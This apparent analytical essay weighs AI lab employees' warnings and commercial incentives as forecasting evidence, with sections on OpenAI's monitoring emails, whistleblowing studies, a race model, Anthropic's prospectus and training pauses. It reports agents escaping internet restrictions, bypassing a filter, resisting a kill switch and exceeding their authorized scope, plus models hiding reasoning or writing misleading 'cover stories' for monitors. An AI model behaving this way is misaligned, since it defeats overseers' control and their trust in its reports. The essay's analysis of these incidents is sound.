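| Coxon, September 2026: AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Technology | The date has not come | No immediate comment | Open |
| Hubinger, September 2026: above 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Technology | The date has not come | He spoke for himself | Open |
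| Robinson, October 2026: OpenAI's safety culture is broken | Fact, judgment | OpenAI's chief futurist accepted the core of the criticism | None in the account by Tom's Hardware | Partly supported |
| Axios' sources, November 2026: many employees think the newest internal models are unsafe to release | Fact, about opinion | No release has tested it yet | Both companies said safety work could slow them down | Open |

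Companies or colleagues have confirmed several of the employees' factual claims, and nobody has refuted one outright, although sources contradict each other about part of the Q* story. None of the forecasts has clearly come true or failed. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the share of confirmed claims doesn't show how often employees are right in general.

### The ignored emails

The strongest case is that of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring. Reporters at The New York Times saw their emails, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times report, which includes the executives' answer that the tests had to move quickly and the employees' statement that no additional security protocols followed.

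OpenAI had published evidence for their complaint in a technical report on August 26, a month before the emails became public. Sabin (2026) summarized the report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A team at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on call looked into the alert and decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

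Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company in an interview with MIT Technology Review. According to a summary of the interview, *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), he called the hacks accidents during tests of experimental models. He said the known break-outs belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, under flawed procedures that OpenAI has since dropped, and that the company now monitors all its training runs, not just deployed models. His statements respond to the charge that OpenAI is still careless, but they also suggest that the two employees had correctly described a gap in its monitoring.

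Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, concluded that OpenAI should replace its management. Dünya's *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış* reported a milder interpretation, that the exchange showed a company giving safety too little priority. Both infer motives from what happened. The emails show that executives heard a complaint about monitoring and put the schedule first, but not that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. In June a monitor raised an alert and the staff let the test continue, so OpenAI also needed someone with the authority and willingness to stop it.

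### Other claims of fact

One of Kokotajlo's claims shows why a company's denial alone shouldn't be enough to mark a warning as wrong. According to the NZ Herald, he said in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks, but that such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Within days, it confirmed to The New York Times that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

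His figures on safety staff are harder to check because they depend on who counts as working on AGI safety. He told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on it and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", not as a coordinated protest. OpenAI could define AGI safety work more broadly, much as it did with the 20% of computing power, and report a larger number without either side lying.

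A complaint about GPT-4o that year was easier to confirm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by management. A representative of the team that ran the tests said the team had completed them but conceded that the schedule was compressed. Both sides therefore agreed that the testing was hurried. That doesn't settle the harder question of whether a week was enough, on which they may have disagreed.

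Robinson knew OpenAI's safety procedures unusually well, because in three and a half years he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, his examples included the Hugging Face intrusion and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to hire people who have made other dangerous technologies safe, and to build in the kind of redundancy that keeps one mistake at a nuclear plant from causing a disaster.

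His former colleagues disagreed about this in exchanges that Mowshowitz collected. Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing models in stages and learning from their use, as "a massive success". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to promote the idea. He objected mainly to companies shipping products with flaws they already know about, since they learn little from doing so.

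Achiam still worked at OpenAI when he agreed with Robinson's criticism, so his agreement is fairly good evidence that safety engineering from other industries has not become established there. "Broken" is Robinson's judgment, and people who accept the same facts can reasonably choose a milder word. A forecaster could ask whether OpenAI will, within a year, give someone from aviation or nuclear safety the power to delay a launch. Anyone could check that, and outsiders would learn more about the culture from the answer than from arguing over the word.

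Coxon's most surprising claim, and one of the easiest to test, was that people who build AI really do fear it could kill everyone and are not saying so to advertise its power. Hubinger confirmed this for himself and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models' reasoning, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But these are only two people's accounts of a company of thousands. Mowshowitz, who talks to many Anthropic employees, has the impression that a good number expect to muddle through. He and Marks could both be right if those employees are more junior or work further from alignment research, but nobody has published a survey that would show whether they are.

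### Why the forecasts remain open

The clearest example of a forecast about a company came from Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles, which included labeling them clearly and keeping them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. She worried that later ones might not, because the company would come to depend on the revenue and have a strong incentive to override its own rules.

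She predicted that the early advertisements would comply with OpenAI's advertising principles, so it won't count against her if they do. She gave no date for the later failure, so her warning can't be proven wrong yet. Her argument depends mostly on incentives that an outsider can see, so her two years at OpenAI add less than they would if she had described executives already discussing a change in the rules. A forecaster could make her warning testable by saving the principles and asking whether OpenAI will have weakened any of them by a given date.

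Forecasts about technology can be hard to judge even when they include numbers. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Kokotajlo's forecast will therefore score the same whether AGI arrives by 2027, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, or doesn't, (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Only a series of such forecasts could show whether he forecasts well.

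Kokotajlo's forecasting record goes back to August 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI that many readers later found unusually accurate. He didn't join OpenAI until 2022, so his success with that forecast can't have come from inside information. It is a reason to trust Kokotajlo himself, but not OpenAI employees in general.

How accurate Kokotajlo's forecast looks could also depend on the definition of AGI. OpenAI told journalists in early September 2026 that its latest model represented AGI, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Almost three months later, Mills reported that even the companies' internal models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Kokotajlo's date could be called too late if OpenAI's model counts as AGI, but if AGI requires the level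 Mills described, it had not arrived when Mills wrote.

Estimates of extinction risk are nearly impossible to score from experience. Suppose one researcher puts the risk over ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives ten safe years a 90% chance and the second gives them 99%, so if those years pass safely, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second is only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which is weak evidence. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the estimates. Coxon's nearest-term forecast has a date but no probability. He told The Wall Street Journal that AI was on course for some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things "could" be out of control by the end of 2027, and a calm 2027 would not contradict that.

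Amodei's response to Coxon shows that people can agree about the technology and still disagree about whether to build it. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he wrote, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Coxon had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. They mainly disagreed about whether any company can responsibly build such systems without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic's chief executive shared the fears of a researcher who had just quit might have predicted a pause, but Anthropic did not pause, at least at first.

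Coxon thought that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American companies more feasible, a hopeful forecast that drew less notice than some of his others. Within days, Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. This gives the forecast some support, although their public statements are not an enforceable agreement.

The most widely read warnings aren't the easiest to check. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread reached 169 million views, 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation of Leike, who had complained about computing power, received. Journalists could verify Leike's complaint, but the most alarming parts of Coxon's thread were about the future.

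### Signals that misled

On November 22, 2023, just after Altman had returned to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his firing about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters's anonymous sources described the letter as one factor in the firing. Some people at OpenAI thought the project, called Q*, might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. It had reportedly solved math problems at the level of grade-school students.

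Another anonymous source soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Toner, who was on the board at the time, later said the board fired Altman because he had withheld information from directors and misled them. The project did exist, however. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released the result as o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Models of this type turned out to be a major advance, so the sources were partly right about the technology. But anyone who concluded in November 2023 that OpenAI had a dangerous AGI, or would keep the discovery to itself, was wrong.

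Employees' hints about unreleased models have caused the same trouble on a smaller scale. In January 2025 an OpenAI researcher posted that he missed doing AI research before the company knew how to create superintelligence. Other posts encouraged speculation that a breakthrough was close. Later that month Altman complained about the hype and wrote that OpenAI was "not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website listing the problems explained that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post.

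Dismissing all such hints after that would also have been a mistake. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has since helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a published proof, but a vague post about superintelligence contains nothing they can check. The employee who writes such a post also benefits if it excites investors and recruits. Even an alarming claim may serve the employee's interests, because a warning that a model is too powerful can make the company look impressive.

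### Warnings that never become public

To know how often employee warnings come true, a forecaster would need to count all of them, including those that managers resolved and those that nobody outside the company heard about. That total is missing, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose that employees at several companies send managers 200 warnings about testing, and that serious incidents follow 10 of them. Journalists later report six of those 10, because an incident makes the old warning newsworthy, and only four of the other 190. A forecaster who counted only the reported warnings would conclude that 60% came true, when the rate for all 200 was 5%.

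A forecaster who hears a new warning before its outcome is known should therefore use the success rate of past warnings that also became public beforehand, rather than the 60%. That rate could be close to 5% if employees leak more or less at random, or much higher if they leak only when they are very worried. Nobody has that figure for frontier developers.

The emails about monitoring became public eleven weeks after the intrusion, too late for any outsider to use them to forecast it. Hitzig, Coxon, Robinson and the people who spoke to Axios went public before anyone could know whether their predictions would come true, so their forecasts will be a fairer test of what outsiders gain from listening to employees. None of those forecasts has been resolved yet.

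The other missing group is colleagues who know the same facts and aren't alarmed. Reporters have good reasons to interview people who quit, and in October New York Magazine ran a cover feature with prominent departed employees. Engineers who think the testing is adequate are less likely to get that kind of coverage, so outsiders rarely learn whether they are complacent or know that the company has recently fixed the problem.

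The Axios report of November 24, 2026 partly fixes this, because it drew on more than two dozen people and recorded their disagreements. They said Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their strongest internal models safe enough for the public. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and those with direct knowledge feared that leaders would choose profit over safety.

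In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply contradicts the sources on the main point. Anthropic's reply partly addresses a proposal that companies could keep their best models for internal use. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's argument, since OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

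Two dozen people would be less than half a percent of the 5,300 employees at Anthropic alone. Some of the sources may not be employees, since Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates. They may also have heard the same arguments in the same meetings. The phrase "many employees" doesn't specify a proportion. The July letter is a better guide to how common the worry is, although it called for tools to slow AI development and took no position on whether a particular model was safe.

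The report's accuracy will be hard to judge later. If neither company releases one of these models by the end of 2027, that will be consistent with the employees' fears, but also with a chip shortage or a decision to keep the best model for research. If a company releases one and nothing goes wrong, the employees may still have been right at the time, because the safeguards may have improved since. The claim about deceptive reasoning is easier to test, because an outside evaluator with access to the models and their logs could look for such reasoning directly.

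### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied employees' information about corporate fraud for much longer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The economists started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and identified who first revealed each fraud. Employees made about 17% of the detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator whose job includes policing such fraud.

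Money made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, they exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up. AI employees who warn about a legal but dangerous practice face similar career risks and can't expect such a reward. If the pattern carries over to AI, outsiders hear about only a small part of what employees know.

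Dyck, Morse and Zingales' sample contains only companies with apparently genuine frauds, so it shows how often employees expose a fraud when there is one (the numerator of a likelihood ratio) but not how often they falsely accuse honest companies (the denominator). *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. From the additional frauds that came to light, the economists concluded that only about a third of frauds are normally detected.

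In *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang came closer to what a forecaster needs. They searched employees' reviews on the job site Glassdoor for language associated with later corporate violations. Their sample included companies with and without violations, so they could test whether the reviews distinguished the two. They also tested their measures on data they hadn't used to build them, which guards against mistaking coincidences for patterns. The reviews improved predictions of misconduct even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. The measures were also associated with later whistleblower complaints.

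Most people who write reviews of their employers complain about pressure, bad managers and ignored rules. Combined, the complaints of many ordinary employees are informative about misconduct that few of them would report. This suggests that an anonymous survey of all staff at an AI company could be more informative than several dramatic resignations, and it would also include employees who aren't worried.

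More complaints don't always mean a worse company, however. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that American companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines afterward. One explanation is that employees report problems when they expect managers to fix them. A frontier developer that published a high number of internal safety complaints might therefore be healthier than one that published a low number, and a forecaster would want to know how many it had resolved.

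Nobody could yet repeat Campbell and Shang's method on frontier developers with much confidence. They had many companies and a public record of legal violations to predict, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, serious incidents are few and mostly recent, and much of the conduct that worries their employees is legal.

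## Commercial incentives and competition

Outsiders can find out what a frontier developer sells, how much it owes and who its competitors are, and use those facts to make forecasts even when no employee discloses anything. But "they'll do whatever makes money" is too vague to be a forecast, because either a quick release or a careful one might make money. A usable forecast requires identifying who makes the decision and what their options are, then estimating what each option would cost and who would pay.

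A forecast of what a developer will do can depend on who would pay for an accident. In an example with invented numbers, a chief executive can release a model now or spend another month on safeguards, which would cost the company $1 billion in sales. Releasing now carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The expected damage is $2 billion in total but only $0.4 billion for the company, so the company gains by releasing now. If a new law made the company pay for all the damage, it would gain by waiting, and the forecast would change even with the same executive in charge. In real cases, nobody knows the probability of an accident or how much of the damage the company would bear, so two forecasters using the same method can reach opposite conclusions if their guesses differ.

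### A race between two teams

How much a developer loses by delaying a month also depends on what competitors do in that month. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this as a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

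A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close together, so a team can overtake a more capable one by dropping precautions.

Take two teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at the same safety level s, and one considers cutting it by a small amount ε:

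- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is 2ε.
- Winning instead of losing to the rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = es, or 0.5s. The cut therefore gains the team 2ε × 0.5s = εs.
- The team would have won half of the races anyway, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/2.

Each team gains by cutting its safety level, s, whenever s is above 1/2, so both end up at 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.375, half the 0.75 it would get if both took full precautions (s = 1). Neither team can fix this alone, because if one stays at s = 1, its rival gains by choosing a lower s.

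If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins and only has to stay far enough ahead that challenging it isn't worth the danger. It chooses safety of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team. With e = 0.5, it chooses safety of 0.2 if its lead is 0.1 and 0.8 if its lead is 0.4.

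The table shows the chance of disaster when µ and e are both 0.5. The formulas hold when µ is small enough that the winner never reaches full safety.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 67% | 75% | 83% |

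More rivals raise the risk of disaster in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If skill matters much more (µ = 4) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%. The risk is lowest throughout when teams have no information about capabilities, which surprised the researchers. Reducing enmity (e) also lowers the risk, and halving it to 0.25 in the two-team example with no information brings the risk to zero.

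Frontier developers are probably closest to the public case, because they publish test scores and can try each other's released models. Leads are also short. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead in paid models for long, and models that anyone can download are about four months behind. In the model, the leader takes the most risk when its lead is narrow, which is also when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy releases the company from its promise to delay.

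The percentages aren't forecasts, however. In the model, teams race once for a single prize, whereas real companies sell one AI system after another. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its teams can't benefit from a reputation for being careful, although Anthropic's leaders think a real company can.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, became public on October 26, 2026, and the company amended it on November 2 and November 10. The most quoted number is how much Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Published totals range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion because they count different things:

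- About $450 billion is The Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, as Mowshowitz quotes it. Anthropic can't cancel most of them.
- At least $518 billion is what Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade, according to a confidential draft that Reuters saw. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried the report).
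- Between $542 billion and $567 billion is Fortune's total, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* breaks down into $417 billion of agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031.
- About $800 billion is a sum that journalists worked out for themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* has one version. MarketWatch got $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this mixes firm commitments with potential spending.
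- $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total in the first amendment, for purchase commitments and leases it had signed by September 30 or since. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

Anthropic's own total is the best of these for most purposes, but the payment dates are more useful to a forecaster than the sum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At that pace, annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly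 less than the amount due in the first year.

Anthropic can afford to slow down for a few months. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised about $105 billion more, before fees, in November, so it could pay the first year's bill without selling anything. The payments are the same whether or not it trains a new model, so a short pause doesn't add to the bill or save much money.

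Holding back new models is harder over several years, because Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and customers want new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. A delay of weeks is therefore believable, but an outsider should be much more skeptical of a promise to stop releasing models for a year.

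Delaying training also costs less at first than delaying a release, but the loss comes later, when the next model is late. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool, so it can use chips that aren't training the next model to earn money from the current one. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that customers wanted more than the company could supply.

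The company's spending on computing suggests that it is in a hurry. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The short-term spending was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Paying extra to get chips sooner is stronger evidence about a company's priorities than an essay about patience, although some of those chips may have gone to waiting customers instead of research.

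### Slowing down alone

Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026 but would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Consistent with that, it warned investors in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ...". Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals.

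But Anthropic had also disclosed among the risks that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to make the model's weights harder to steal. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, alongside *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had caused the delay, that smaller research runs would continue, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough in January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to security, safeguards and similar teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

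Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that only Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. It also notes that the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. These are good objections, and they match what the accounts would lead one to expect, since Anthropic delayed work that brings in no money yet and kept selling the rest. Still, it would have been wrong to read the company's position as "never slow down unless rivals do."

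Investors' reaction doesn't help much in judging how costly the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close, which forces some funds to buy.

Amodei argues that caution also brings a company business. His best evidence concerns recruitment. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. He added that the same sometimes happens with customers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices.

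The evidence about customers is weaker. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, downloadable models handled more than half the text in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers there evidently pay extra for Claude, but they may be paying for better answers. Anthropic told investors that each new version had increased sales, which suggests that capability attracts customers. A better test would be a safeguard that makes the product slightly worse. If customers who know the reason stay, or new ones come because of it, Amodei is right about customers too.

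### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement about something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked the statements with reasonable care. As a result, many people with money at stake read each draft.

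This makes a factual statement in a prospectus a costly signal of the tied-hands kind, because the company pays heavily for it only if it is false. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which doubts almost everything else about the delayed training run, accepts that Anthropic did move something. Blog posts differ less from prospectuses now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because investors who buy on the market can also sue over a misleading post. However, they generally have to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless.

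Most of the warnings are nearly worthless as evidence because of the same law. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but almost never for including one, so lawyers include everything. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, where finance professor Jay Ritter says long lists are common. A careful company and a careless one would both warn that hackers could steal their data, so that warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

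Anthropic's list also includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, observed that the company had been talking about such risks for years. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Readers who already knew his estimate learned little from the vaguer warning in the prospectus.

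Readers can learn more from figures, past events, and changes between versions. The November 2 amendment included a new sentence saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a condition that Rijo says could trigger extra safety rules. The statement is still hedged, but Anthropic did not copy it from another company's filing and added it within a week. A forecaster could reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that Anthropic will announce it has reached the threshold.

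### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders know its finances mostly from leaks. In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. If that figure is right, OpenAI's recurring revenue was about the same as Anthropic's, though companies calculate it in different ways. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

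OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman then called going public this year "ill-advised". The company plans to wait until 2027 and see how the market receives other listings, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. For now it doesn't have to report to public shareholders every quarter, which should make an embarrassing pause easier to bear. It still has to persuade private investors, but they are fewer and can ask for details in confidence, so they may react less to headlines and more to what they learn about the models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safety troubles in August and September contributed to the postponement or whether doubts about an AI bubble were enough to cause it.

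Going public can both add to and relieve the commercial pressure on a developer. Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, based on shares outstanding. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as insiders become free to sell in stages around the first earnings reports (The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026)). Managers in that position would want to release a strong new model before each report. But the company has already raised its money and doesn't need to please investors to survive the year. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic's launches start to cluster in the weeks before earnings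 reports, that will be evidence against his claim.

Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, while Anthropic told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from AI. Advertising income could make Google and Meta more cautious, because delaying a model doesn't threaten that income, or more reckless, because it can cover years of losses on AI. Their record doesn't support the first possibility very well. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Google DeepMind and Meta both scored below Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend far more on selling models. Other differences between the companies could explain the scores, but the scores are still a reason not to treat a second source of income as a sign of caution.

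Google also profits when Anthropic does well. It owns shares in the company, resells its models and will receive about $121.3 billion for cloud computing. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, stands to receive up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at roughly $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These deals lower e in the race model, because a supplier that loses to Anthropic still gets paid. They could also make Google and SpaceX want Anthropic to grow quickly, an effect the model leaves out.

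### Refusing the Pentagon

The method is easiest to test on decisions that cost a company money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". As Nolan recounts, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

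Amodei and his colleagues could accept the terms, refuse them or keep negotiating. They did not accept. A forecaster who considered only sales would have predicted that they would, because the customer was large and could punish a refusal, and the company was a few months from filing to sell shares.

A forecaster who considered recruitment might have done better. If many of Anthropic's researchers joined because of its principles, giving in could have driven away people who are very hard to replace. But considering more incentives also adds reasons to accept. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A forecaster in January would have needed some idea of how many researchers would leave and how many customers would hesitate,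 and nobody outside the company had either figure.

Anthropic's revenue later grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, so the penalty didn't cripple the company. Sales might still have grown faster without the dispute, and in February Anthropic could not have known how customers would react to its refusal. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would stop training a model, which would involve a quite different kind of loss.

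### OpenAI's pauses and a model it shelved

OpenAI's pause of August 18, 2026 covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company had stopped for two weeks the part of this training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

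The second pause was broader. In late September OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

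Competition should have made all of this less likely. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available. OpenAI was also raising money. A forecaster who knew only those facts would naturally have predicted that OpenAI would release its next model on time.

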